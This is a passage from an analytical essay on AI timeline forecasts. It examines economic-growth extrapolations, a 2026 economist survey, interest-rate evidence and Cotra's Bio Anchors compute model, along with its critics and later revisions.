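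The two priors disagree because they place this century in different classes. One class is all the centuries of human existence, in which this century has no special claim to importance. The other is the centuries in which a scientific field has worked towards AGI, of which this is one of the first two. The second class seems the better guide to whether AGI will arrive. A longer future raises the stakes of AGI's arrival but doesn't make AGI harder to build.

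## Checking the claim against economic growth

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries. If AI took over the work of advancing science and technology, Karnofsky thinks growth might reach 100% a year or more, so that output would double every year instead of every 20 or 30 years. A sceptic can reply that the world doesn't change that fast, that growth in the richest countries has stagnated, and that a technology about to transform the economy ought to be speeding up growth already. Karnofsky finds this reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

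For later dates, he answers that two centuries is a short part of economic history. Growth has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years, and extending that longer trend gives explosive growth within decades. How strong the evidence for transformative AI needs to be therefore depends partly on which trend better predicts future growth.

### Roodman's extrapolation

The best-known attempt to extend the long trend is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy. Roodman fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The estimates rise from $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people living on $400 each, to $73.6 trillion. The early figures are rough. The first two are 5,000 years apart, and until 1800 the figures mostly reflect population, because most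 people lived barely above subsistence.

Exponential growth has a constant rate and so a constant doubling time. It fits these figures badly, since early doublings probably took millennia and the latest took 19 years. Roodman's model lets the growth rate g depend on the size of the economy, Y:

g = sY^B.

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly size affects growth. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and a larger economy grows faster if B is positive. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the model, estimates B at 0.55.

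With that value, each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 63 years, at which point the economy becomes infinitely large. From any starting point, the time left is 1/(Bg).

The full model adds random shocks, so Roodman could simulate history many times with different results. In one of 20 simulated histories the economy explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. When he started the simulations from the real economy of 2019, the chance of never exploding was about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. The median year for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

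Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gives Roodman's result as explosive growth by 2043 to 2065. Those dates are for an earlier milestone, the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) puts the model's median for that year at 2043 and its 80% range at 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky's range thus seems to run from the median to the 90th percentile, omitting the half of the distribution before 2043. Interpolating between Davidson's percentiles gives a chance of reaching this milestone of roughly 18% by 2036 and 83% by 2060.

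Nobody takes these figures literally, most obviously because output can't be infinite. The model also fits the last two centuries poorly. When Roodman used only the data before a given date to predict the next figure, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four figures since 1990 were low. According to Davidson, the model's median growth rate for 2019 is 7.1%, about twice the real one. In the model, this shortfall is due to chance and will soon pass. With 7.1% growth, the formula above gives a date of 2045, 26 years after 2019. With 3.5% growth, it gives 2071, 52 years after 2019.

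Davidson built an alternative to Roodman's model based on observed growth. It divides history into periods in which the economy grew by 60%, records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next, and draws future changes at random from that list, favouring recent ones. The median date for explosive growth moves to 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. Davidson suspects that this model gives too much weight to recent slow growth, and that Roodman's gives too little. Both are reasonable treatments of the same data, but their medians differ by 50 years, which is a good reason not to use either as a forecast.

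An earlier projection of this kind has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of world population and predicted, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is weeks away, and population growth has instead halved since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968.

Roodman concludes that a model that reaches infinity is outside the range in which it works. For instance, new ideas take time to spread, but in his equations they spread instantly. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model projected a collapse instead of explosive growth. He reads the projection of explosive growth as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It could surge or crash, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge.

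### The loop behind accelerating growth

Roodman's curve was fitted to data, but economists also have a good explanation for why growth would speed up. Unlike a tractor, an idea can be used by any number of people at once.

He illustrates this with an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output per year. Suppose that over a generation people invest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If investment rises in proportion to output, each input grows by four units in the next generation, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, the same rate of investment would have given output of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

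For most of history, new ideas led to more ideas by increasing the population. A better plough fed more people, and more people came up with more improvements. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880. After that, people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output raised incomes instead of population. On this account, growth should have stopped accelerating around then, and it did. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. The same change explains why von Foerster's population curve failed.

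The evidence for the loop is suggestive at best. Davidson cites work by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions that had no contact with one another for some 10,000 years, from Flinders Island off Tasmania to the whole of Eurasia. Without exception, the larger a region's population at the start, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. This fits the loop, but five cases are few and the regions differed in many other ways. Most researchers instead treat the industrial revolution as a single jump, with no steady acceleration before it. The ancient figures are too uncertain to settle the question. If there was a single jump, another would be harder to predict but still possible.

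Steady growth is just as hard to explain. In many models that produce it, some quantity has to take an exact value, and the slightest deviation makes growth explode or die away. Davidson thinks the most likely explanation, with a probability of about 75%, is that ideas have become harder to find while the number of researchers has grown fast enough to compensate. But the UN expects population growth to slow sharply this century, so under this explanation economic growth should slow too. Forecasting 2% a year until 2100 because growth has always been 2% therefore has less theoretical support than it might seem.

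### Davidson's case for and against explosive growth

Davidson mainly argues that AI could restore the loop, with machines taking the place of the extra people. He finds that standard growth models, including those designed to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century, typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough.

In a simple model where every task is automated and technology stops improving, the economy grows at a rate of As − δ, where A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, s is the share of output invested, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If s is 25%, δ is 7% and a dollar of capital yields 33 cents a year, growth is only about 1%. For 30% growth, a dollar of capital has to yield about $1.48 a year, so machines must produce output worth their cost in roughly eight months. That is conceivable for a chip that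 does a professional's work but much harder for a power station. In this model, automation therefore leads to 30% growth only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce.

A common objection is that research has diminishing returns. For the American economy as a whole, Davidson quotes an estimate of −2.1 for φ, which measures how much past discoveries help new ones. At that value, doubling all the research ever done improves technology by only 25%. He replies that the models already include this effect, and that the number of AI researchers could grow fast enough to overcome it. Estimates of φ for computer hardware and machine-learning software are also far higher, at 0.8 and 0.85.

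Others object that no country has ever sustained growth above about 10%. Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have been wrong in the past. World growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few centuries more to reach 3%.

I would expect most economists to press the bottleneck objection hardest.

 

Partly automated research can go only as fast as the steps left to people, and the same limit could apply to the whole economy. Davidson gives the example of farming, where machines made food so cheap that agriculture is now a small part of rich economies and further progress in it hardly raises total output. Philippe Aghion and colleagues built this idea into a growth model in which every task is essential, so the tasks that are hardest to improve eventually determine how fast the economy grows.

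Davidson accepts that this could prevent explosive growth, but points out that a bottleneck takes time to slow growth. If a tenth of all work must stay human, and everyone moves into it as machines take over the rest, output can rise at most tenfold. Explosive growth of 30% a year could therefore last nearly nine years before stalling. The limit also disappears if people find ways to automate the remaining tasks or do without them.

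Regulation, mining and slow physical experiments could also hold growth back. Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that some such bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, since the rewards for removing it would be huge and a single country could be enough. He admits he spent very little time on this question, although much depends on it.

Davidson gives more weight to the lack of early signs. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether the American economy was heading for explosive growth, using data up to 2014. Five suggested that it was not, and the other two suggested a trend so slow that explosive growth would begin around 2100. This lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100.

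He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance of explosive growth if it does at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. His tentative best guess is about 30%, though he says that on another day it might be 15% or 60%. He gives a higher probability, about 40%, to growth per person falling to 1.5% a year or less.

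These figures are compatible with Karnofsky's only if transformative AI is defined by a capability, such as PASTA. His two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, multiplied by a one-third chance that it causes explosive growth, then gives a 22% chance of explosive growth. Cotra's definition requires growth to become ten times faster, and on that definition his estimate is more than double Davidson's best guess.

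### What economists expected in 2026

Davidson could find only one thorough survey of experts on growth to 2100, and it didn't mention AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked about AI directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer on average. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers partly corrected for this difference by reweighting.

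Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it now:

- In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and cuts years of research to months or days.

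The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They then forecast American economic growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table shows their median forecasts of yearly growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
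| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario comes close to PASTA and goes further in robotics. The economists' 14% by 2030 is therefore at least as bold a forecast as Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036, though respondents only had to judge which scenario would fit best, not whether every detail would come true. Yet they expect such machines to add just one percentage point to growth. Assuming rapid progress, their median 90th-percentile forecast for growth in the late 2040s is 7%.

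This weakens the objection from slow growth, at least against forecasts of capability. The objection holds only if AI able to automate research would raise measured growth. If growth would stay near 3.5% even 15 years after such AI arrived, today's growth is very weak evidence about how close it is. But anyone who accepts the economists' view should give a very low probability to transformative AI in Cotra's sense.

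The economists' view may still be too conservative. Growing at 3.5% instead of 2.5% for twenty years would leave the economy only about a fifth larger than it would otherwise be, a small gain from machines that outperform people at most work. The questionnaire supplied past growth figures, which may have kept answers close to them. But the economists also had reasons for their forecasts, including slow adoption, infrastructure shortages and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth comes mainly from how much they think highly capable AI would change the economy, and less from how soon they expect it. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore not resolve most of that disagreement.

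### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer another check, because investors lose money if they are wrong about the future. In a 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. In both cases lenders would demand more interest. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood.

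How high interest rates should be depends on when transformative AI is expected. In the extreme case, money is worthless to a lender once it arrives, because everyone is either rich or dead. The lender would then treat its arrival like a default and charge extra interest roughly equal to the chance of it arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already. Someone who expects an even chance of transformative AI within five years should demand about 15 percentage points more on a five-year loan. Karnofsky's 2021 probabilities would add only 0.7 points to a 15-year loan and 1.6 points to a 30-year one, if his "more than 10%" is read as exactly 10%.

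Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI within a few years. They are much weaker evidence against a forecast like Karnofsky's, since other influences can easily move long-term rates by a point or more. Heavy government borrowing would also raise rates, so a rise since 2023 would not show that investors had changed their minds about AI.

The link between AI and interest rates is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. But if AI leads to new goods, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall. Someone who thinks disaster likely but not certain may also keep saving in case they survive.

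*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason why expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates. In its model, income that once went to workers goes to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially even under moderate assumptions. If that is right, low rates are stronger evidence against the idea that markets expect transformative AI soon.

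Chow and colleagues acknowledge that markets could be wrong. An investor who thinks so can bet on higher interest rates, but the bet will pay off in time to be useful only if other investors come to agree before transformative AI arrives. People who expect it soon therefore have little incentive to correct the price.

The argument also depends on the growth that economists doubt. If automated research raises growth by one percentage point, as the economists in the 2026 survey expect, people would have only slightly less reason to save, and real rates might rise by a point or two. Investors could then expect PASTA within ten years and still lend at rates close to today's.

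## Estimating when enough computing power becomes affordable

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with that year's methods, and when someone could afford it. She started from how anyone would build transformative AI, and economic growth and interest rates provide little information about that. Readers call her report "Bio Anchors" because its estimates start from the human brain and its evolution. Karnofsky found it more informative than any other forecast of transformative AI and based his own three probabilities largely on it. Cotra was more guarded, and warned in the post that released it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that many of the inputs were still changing.

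Earlier forecasters used the brain in a simpler way. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that computers reached that processing power in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra's explanation is that a computer able to run something like a brain is useless until someone finds the right program. Developers now find it by training, in which a computer runs a neural network on many examples and keeps adjusting the network's parameters, its internal settings. Training takes vastly more computation than running the finished model, and Moravec had left it out.

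Her method has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs each second.
2. Estimate in six ways, called anchors, how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.
3. Weight the anchors and combine them into one probability distribution.
4. Project how fast algorithms improve, how fast computation gets cheaper and how much the largest project will spend.
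5. For each year, work out the largest affordable training run and the probability that it is large enough.

### From a brain to a training run

The brain estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. A brain has very roughly 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes a signal about once a second, and Carlsmith counts each signal as one to ten FLOP. This gives a central figure of about 10^15 FLOP per second, in a range from 10^13 to 10^17.

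Many people object that something as mysterious as the brain must do more computation than that. Cotra told Filan that Carlsmith had considered many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible. The brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so the processes inside a neuron would have to take about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much.

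Cotra then assumes that a transformative model would be ten times as large as a brain, at 10^16 FLOP per second. She divides by ten because the model needn't do everything a person can do, and multiplies by about a hundred because human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones. For example, a camera has fewer megapixels than an eye and takes more energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are far more expensive to produce.

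A model of this size would have about 10^15 parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Larger networks need more training examples, and from the record of earlier models Cotra derives a training requirement of about

H × 10^30 FLOP.

H is the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. She measures it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time in which a model handles as much data as a person does in a second, such as three or four words of text. Her figures imply that training takes around 10^14 separate tries (10^30 divided by the model's 10^16 FLOP per second). Training is already expensive if each try lasts a second, and it costs nearly 30,000 times as much if the model has to finish an eight-hour job before anyone can tell how well it did.

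Nobody knows the right value of H, so Cotra uses three ranges: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (about 12 days to about 32 years). Each range corresponds to one of the six anchors.

The other anchors replace some or all of this reasoning:

- The lifetime anchor counts the computation of one brain growing up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, that is only 10^24 FLOP, barely more than GPT-3 needed. Cotra raises the median to 10^28, partly because human designs are less efficient and partly because the low figure would imply that some systems of 2019 had a good chance of being transformative.
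- The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Some 10^20 animals alive at any moment, at 10^5 FLOP per second each, for 10^16 seconds, give 10^41 FLOP. The average animal in this sum is about as complex as a nematode worm.
- The genome anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and assumes a long horizon. The idea is that evolution searched for compact genomes that grow into large brains, and that researchers might do something similar.

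The medians below come from Epoch AI, and the weights come from Astral Codex Ten's account. Epoch AI gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, which looks like a mistake.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Tries of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
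| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tries of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tries of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in history | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra leaves the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Each anchor is a wide distribution around its median, and the combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

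### What the largest project can afford

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra expects the price to halve every two and a half years until computation is a million times cheaper. In the years before she wrote, it had been halving only every three or four years, but she expects new chips to restore the faster trend. She also expects better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She forecasts that spending on the largest training run will reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the richest country. At its height, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.5% of American GDP.

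Take the medium-horizon anchor as an example. At 2020 prices its 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $3 × 10^17, more than 3,000 times what the world produces in a year. The effective compute that the largest project can buy in year t, measured in FLOP at 2020 efficiency, is

10^9 × 2^((t − 2025)/2) × 10^17 × 2^((t − 2020)/2.5) × 2^((t − 2020)/2.5).

I estimate affordable computing power by multiplying spending in dollars, FLOP per dollar and the gain from better algorithms, for which I use the middle of Cotra's range. This gives 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for 2025. Reaching 3 × 10^34 FLOP requires about 24 doublings, which would take nearly 19 years at 1.3 doublings a year.

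The spending limit delays this slightly. If American GDP was $20 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, spending reaches the limit of 1% of GDP in 2042, at about $385 billion, and then grows only as fast as the economy. The training run becomes affordable in 2044, at a cost of $410 billion. By then a dollar buys about 850 times as much computation as in 2020, and better algorithms have cut the computation required by the same factor, to 3.5 × 10^31 FLOP. If algorithms improve at the faster or slower end of Cotra's range, the year is 2041 or 2046.

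This calculation gives the year for a single value of the compute requirement. To get a probability, the model compares the largest affordable training run with the whole distribution of requirements. In 2036, the inputs above allow a run of about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. That covers most of the lifetime anchor's distribution and a good part of the short-horizon anchor's, but little of the others.

### The output, and what affordability leaves out

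*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the model's probability of transformative AI by 2036 as roughly 15%, with a median of about 2050. Epoch AI gives the exact median as 2052 and the probability by 2100 as about 78%. None of the summaries gives a figure for 2060, but interpolating between these points puts it at 55% to 60%.

These are probabilities that someone could afford the training run, and Cotra doesn't expect TAI to arrive exactly when someone can. She thinks the model gives too high a probability for the next few years, because regulation or some other obstacle could delay TAI. She thinks it gives too low a probability for dates more than about 50 years away, because researchers will probably have found ways to build TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020 by then.

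Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through the giant trial-and-error training run whose cost the model estimates. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first, attract money and spread through the economy. Their use would give firms data on how the work gets done, and the systems would become less narrow. At some point a combination of them would automate enough research to be transformative, without any single "master run". On this view, the year when such a run becomes affordable is only a rough marker of when computing power has become plentiful.

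### Whether brains are a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that the first AGI will need 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. He argued that they presumably use computation in very different ways too, and that not knowing the details is no reason to expect the amounts to match.

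Astral Codex Ten makes the same objection with a parody. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will too once their ships are as big as the Moon. He extrapolates the growth in ship length and predicts that this will happen in 2052.

A good reply is that computation can make up for missing knowledge in a way that the size of a ship can't. In principle, a programmer who knows nothing about Go strategy could win by searching every possible game, and researchers who don't understand intelligence could rerun evolution. Better understanding reduces the computation needed. This makes it reasonable to treat the evolution anchor as roughly an upper limit, but it supports the brain-sized anchors less well, because for those Cotra has to guess how close researchers will come to nature's efficiency.

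*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) is harsher about the evolution anchor. Nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation in that anchor but had no bearing on how humans evolved, and the essay treats keeping such a number as a sign that the reasoning behind the other anchors is also unreliable. I think including nematodes does little harm when the anchor serves as an upper limit. But Cotra gives it a 10% weight as a possible requirement, so including them makes her forecast later.

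Yudkowsky also thought the dates were too late. He expected progress to come from new kinds of algorithm that use computation differently, and argued that a smooth halving of the required computation every few years can't represent them. By his reckoning, Cotra's rate implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, 2006 techniques with 50 times the computation should match the AI of 2021, and they plainly could not.

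Mark Xu, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, answered that each algorithm improves with more computation only up to a point, and that a new one helps mainly by raising that point. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, gave an example from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, but no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 software up to 2015 standards. Algorithms therefore look indispensable for reaching a recent level of performance, even though they look unimportant for reaching an old one.

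A new kind of algorithm could also take decades to find or need more computation than today's, and Moravec did expect AI too early. Yudkowsky replies that the computation required lies somewhere between what evolution's blind search used and what a child's efficient learning uses, and that new ideas should bring it closer to the child's. He adds that people will keep looking for such ideas, so AI will arrive before 2050 if present methods work quickly or if someone finds better ones in the meantime. This is a fair reason to move some probability earlier, though it doesn't establish a date.

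### Horizon length and the weights

The technical reviewers disagreed most about horizon length. With the inputs above, the short-horizon median becomes affordable in 2037 and the long-horizon median in 2054, a difference of 17 years. The right horizon length depends on whether a model can learn long tasks by learning short ones. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that has practised writing the next good sentence, which might produce a whole essay without ever training on complete essays. Nobody knows whether a model could learn to run a research project in the same way. Some reviewers thought that all the important tasks could be learned from short ones, and Karnofsky agrees that Cotra's treatment is too cautious here.

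Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that recent AI systems rule out the anchor for horizons of seconds, because they can complete tasks that take people hours. But the length of the tasks a model can complete is different from the length of each attempt it needs in training. Language models do much of their learning by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon. If such models can then do hours of work, that supports the reviewers who thought short horizons would be enough.

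The weights on the anchors are Cotra's judgement and can't be checked against data. Astral Codex Ten instead gave 20% each to the lifetime, genome, evolution, short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, and nothing to the long-horizon anchor. It also cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP and assumed slower economic growth, slower hardware progress and faster algorithmic progress. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. The more recent essay adds that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

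*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* argues that this is not reassuring. Averaging reduces random errors when several sound methods measure the same thing, but it can also hide that some of the methods are nonsense. A minister would have good reason to replace an economist whose lowest growth forecast assumed the Second Coming and whose highest assumed gifts of alien technology, even if the average looked sensible.

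The cancelling also applies only to the median. The 2036 probability comes mostly from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have a quarter of the weight. Giving them half the weight would make that probability much higher, and we couldn't use the median to determine which weighting was right.

### Whether computation is the bottleneck

Karnofsky concedes that besides paying for computation, researchers have to run experiments and, above all, set up the trial and error so that a model gets a huge number of tries at the real task. This is easy for predicting text but might be prohibitively hard for scientific research, and some tasks might not be learnable by trial and error at all.

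Historical evidence still supports giving computation the most weight. Epoch AI notes that researchers proposed many successful deep-learning methods decades before there was enough computation to make them competitive. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argues that computation probably explains more of the progress in AI than human labour does, because the computation used has grown by many orders of magnitude and the labour by only a few. Growth figures alone couldn't separate the two effects if both inputs had risen in perfect step, but he also cites other evidence, including chess experiments that Christiano commissioned, which he says tends to show that hardware contributed more.

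A comment under *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that even people who think data is the bottleneck can use Cotra's framework, by raising the estimate of how much computation is required and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This is true, but almost all the difficulty would then be in estimating those new inputs. The blogger nostalgebraist similarly complained that the elaborate model added little to the assumption that computation keeps getting cheaper.

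### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky accepts most of these criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and so arrive at a best guess. Her model omits things that are almost certain to matter, so he uses it to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could hold rather than to make a best guess.

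| TAI by | His estimate | Lowest he could sympathise with | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | Two thirds | One third | 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems, roughly the time between the Apple IIe's release and Karnofsky's writing. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then. On most subjects, he would take that to mean a 60% to 65% chance of arrival, but he lowers it to 50% because of the burden of proof. By 2100 developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed, and they would have had more time since Karnofsky wrote than programmable computers had existed before then.

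He thinks several uncertain things would have to go right for transformative AI to arrive by 2036. Fifteen years might be too short to assemble the data and training environments, and long-horizon training would still be far too expensive. But profitable AI could attract investment that speeds up hardware and algorithms, which would make AI more profitable.

These limits are looser than the word "bounding" suggests. If computation can't overcome the obstacle, having plenty of it in 2060 is no reason to expect TAI by then, and the 25% minimum rests on Karnofsky's sense of what 40 years of effort can achieve. It is reasonable to have a view on that, but Davidson tried to measure something similar, and his central estimate for AGI by 2060 was 13%.

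### The projections after six years

In 2025 John Crox compared later forecasts of this kind with Epoch AI's measurements, and Astral Codex Ten applied his comparison to Cotra's forecasts. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, but she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress.

| Growth per year | Cotra's inputs after 2025 | Epoch AI's figures, from Crox |
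|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest runs | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold |

The first column follows from the inputs in the worked example. Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's total as 3.6-fold, presumably because she expected spending to grow faster before 2025 than after.

Her forecast of raw computation for 2025 was certainly not too low. At her projected prices, a billion dollars would have bought 4 × 10^26 FLOP. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* cites a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's work, which gives about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5.

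Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the OpenAI study that Davidson also used, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The study found a 44-fold reduction in the computing needed for image recognition over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear target. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or at the frontier, much as in Christiano's chess example. Even without her adjustment, her estimate of the annual rate would have been little more than half the current one.

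To rerun the medium-horizon example, I start from 10^26 FLOP in 2025, multiply by five years of threefold annual gains in algorithms, and let effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year. It reaches 3 × 10^34 FLOP at the end of 2030 instead of in 2044. If I keep Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware and change only the one about algorithms, the year is 2032, so that assumption accounts for nearly all of the difference. Crox's recalculation of a later model by Davidson, which extends Cotra's, gives AGI in 2030.

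The next table repeats both calculations for every anchor's median and keeps Cotra's limit on spending.

| Anchor | Affordable on 2020 inputs | Affordable at current growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2027 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2040 |

The later dates in both columns are probably too early, because Cotra also assumes a limit on how far algorithms can improve. For the evolution anchor to become affordable in 2040, algorithms would have to be more than a billion times as efficient as in 2020, which is implausible.

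The dates for the next few years depend on spending. At Cotra's hardware prices, the medium-horizon run would cost about $90 billion at the end of 2030, but her original spending path allowed $8 billion. Hardware prices fall much more slowly than training computation grows, so to sustain that growth developers would have to increase spending and training time by a combined factor of 2.7 every year. At that rate, spending would reach 1% of American GDP in 2032, unless shortages of power or chips prevent it.

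With faster growth, a thousandfold error in the horizon length moves the estimated date by about three years, down from 8 to 12. The growth rate matters far more, but Cotra's model used single values for hardware and algorithmic progress, while letting the computing requirement vary over 22 orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued that the model should have used distributions for both kinds of progress. Because it didn't, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

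These growth rates don't reflect one important change. Since about 2024, developers have improved results by letting models use more computation while answering a question, as well as by training them on more. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* sees this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with much less extra training than earlier generations needed. Astral Codex Ten considers the change too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. A commenter on the first essay agrees with Astral Codex Ten, because computation at answering time soon costs more than hiring a person. On any of these views, training computation measures what a system can do less completely than it did in 2020.

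One of Karnofsky's reasons for capping the 2036 probability at 50% also fails if current rates continue. He assumed long-horizon training would still be unaffordable by then, but it would become affordable in 2034. His other reason, that data and training environments might not be ready, doesn't depend on the price of computation.

The new dates also mean that the anchors can soon be tested. The lifetime anchor's median is already affordable on these figures and TAI has not visibly arrived, which counts slightly against that anchor, though it never had more than 5% of the weight. If growth continues and there is still no TAI at the end of 2030, anchors with 65% of the weight will have passed their medians. The probability that every anchor is much too low should then rise from 10%, but to less than the 29% we would get by dropping those anchors and rescaling the rest. Dropping them would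 be too drastic because each anchor is a wide distribution and a developer needs time to use the computation it can afford.

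## Extrapolating measured progress and the automation of AI research

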